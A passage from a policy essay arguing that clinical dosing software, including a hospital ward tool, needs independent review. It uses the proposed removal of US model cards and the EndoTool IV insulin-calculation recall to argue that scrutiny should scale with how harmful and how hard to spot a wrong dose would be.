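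The argument for removing the US model cards is weaker. The government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. But the government proposed removing the cards within a year of their introduction, which left little time to demonstrate their utility. Bedside use is also the wrong test, because the cards are more useful to a pharmacist deciding whether to buy a tool, who might notice that nobody tested it on patients with kidney disease.

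Supporters of lighter rules also rely on clinicians to catch mistakes. That is reasonable for a drug-interaction warning, which a pharmacist can look up, but much less so for a moderate overdose, which is hard to notice. Device law helps hospitals learn about such faults. The public knows about the faulty insulin calculations in EndoTool IV because the product was a device and the FDA published the recall. If the same fault occurred in exempt software, the developer might fix it without telling hospitals whose patients had already received the wrong doses.

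Review should therefore be stricter when a wrong dose could do more harm or would be harder for a clinician to spot. By that standard, the ward tool needs an independent assessment whether it shows one dose or three, and whether a company or the hospital built it.
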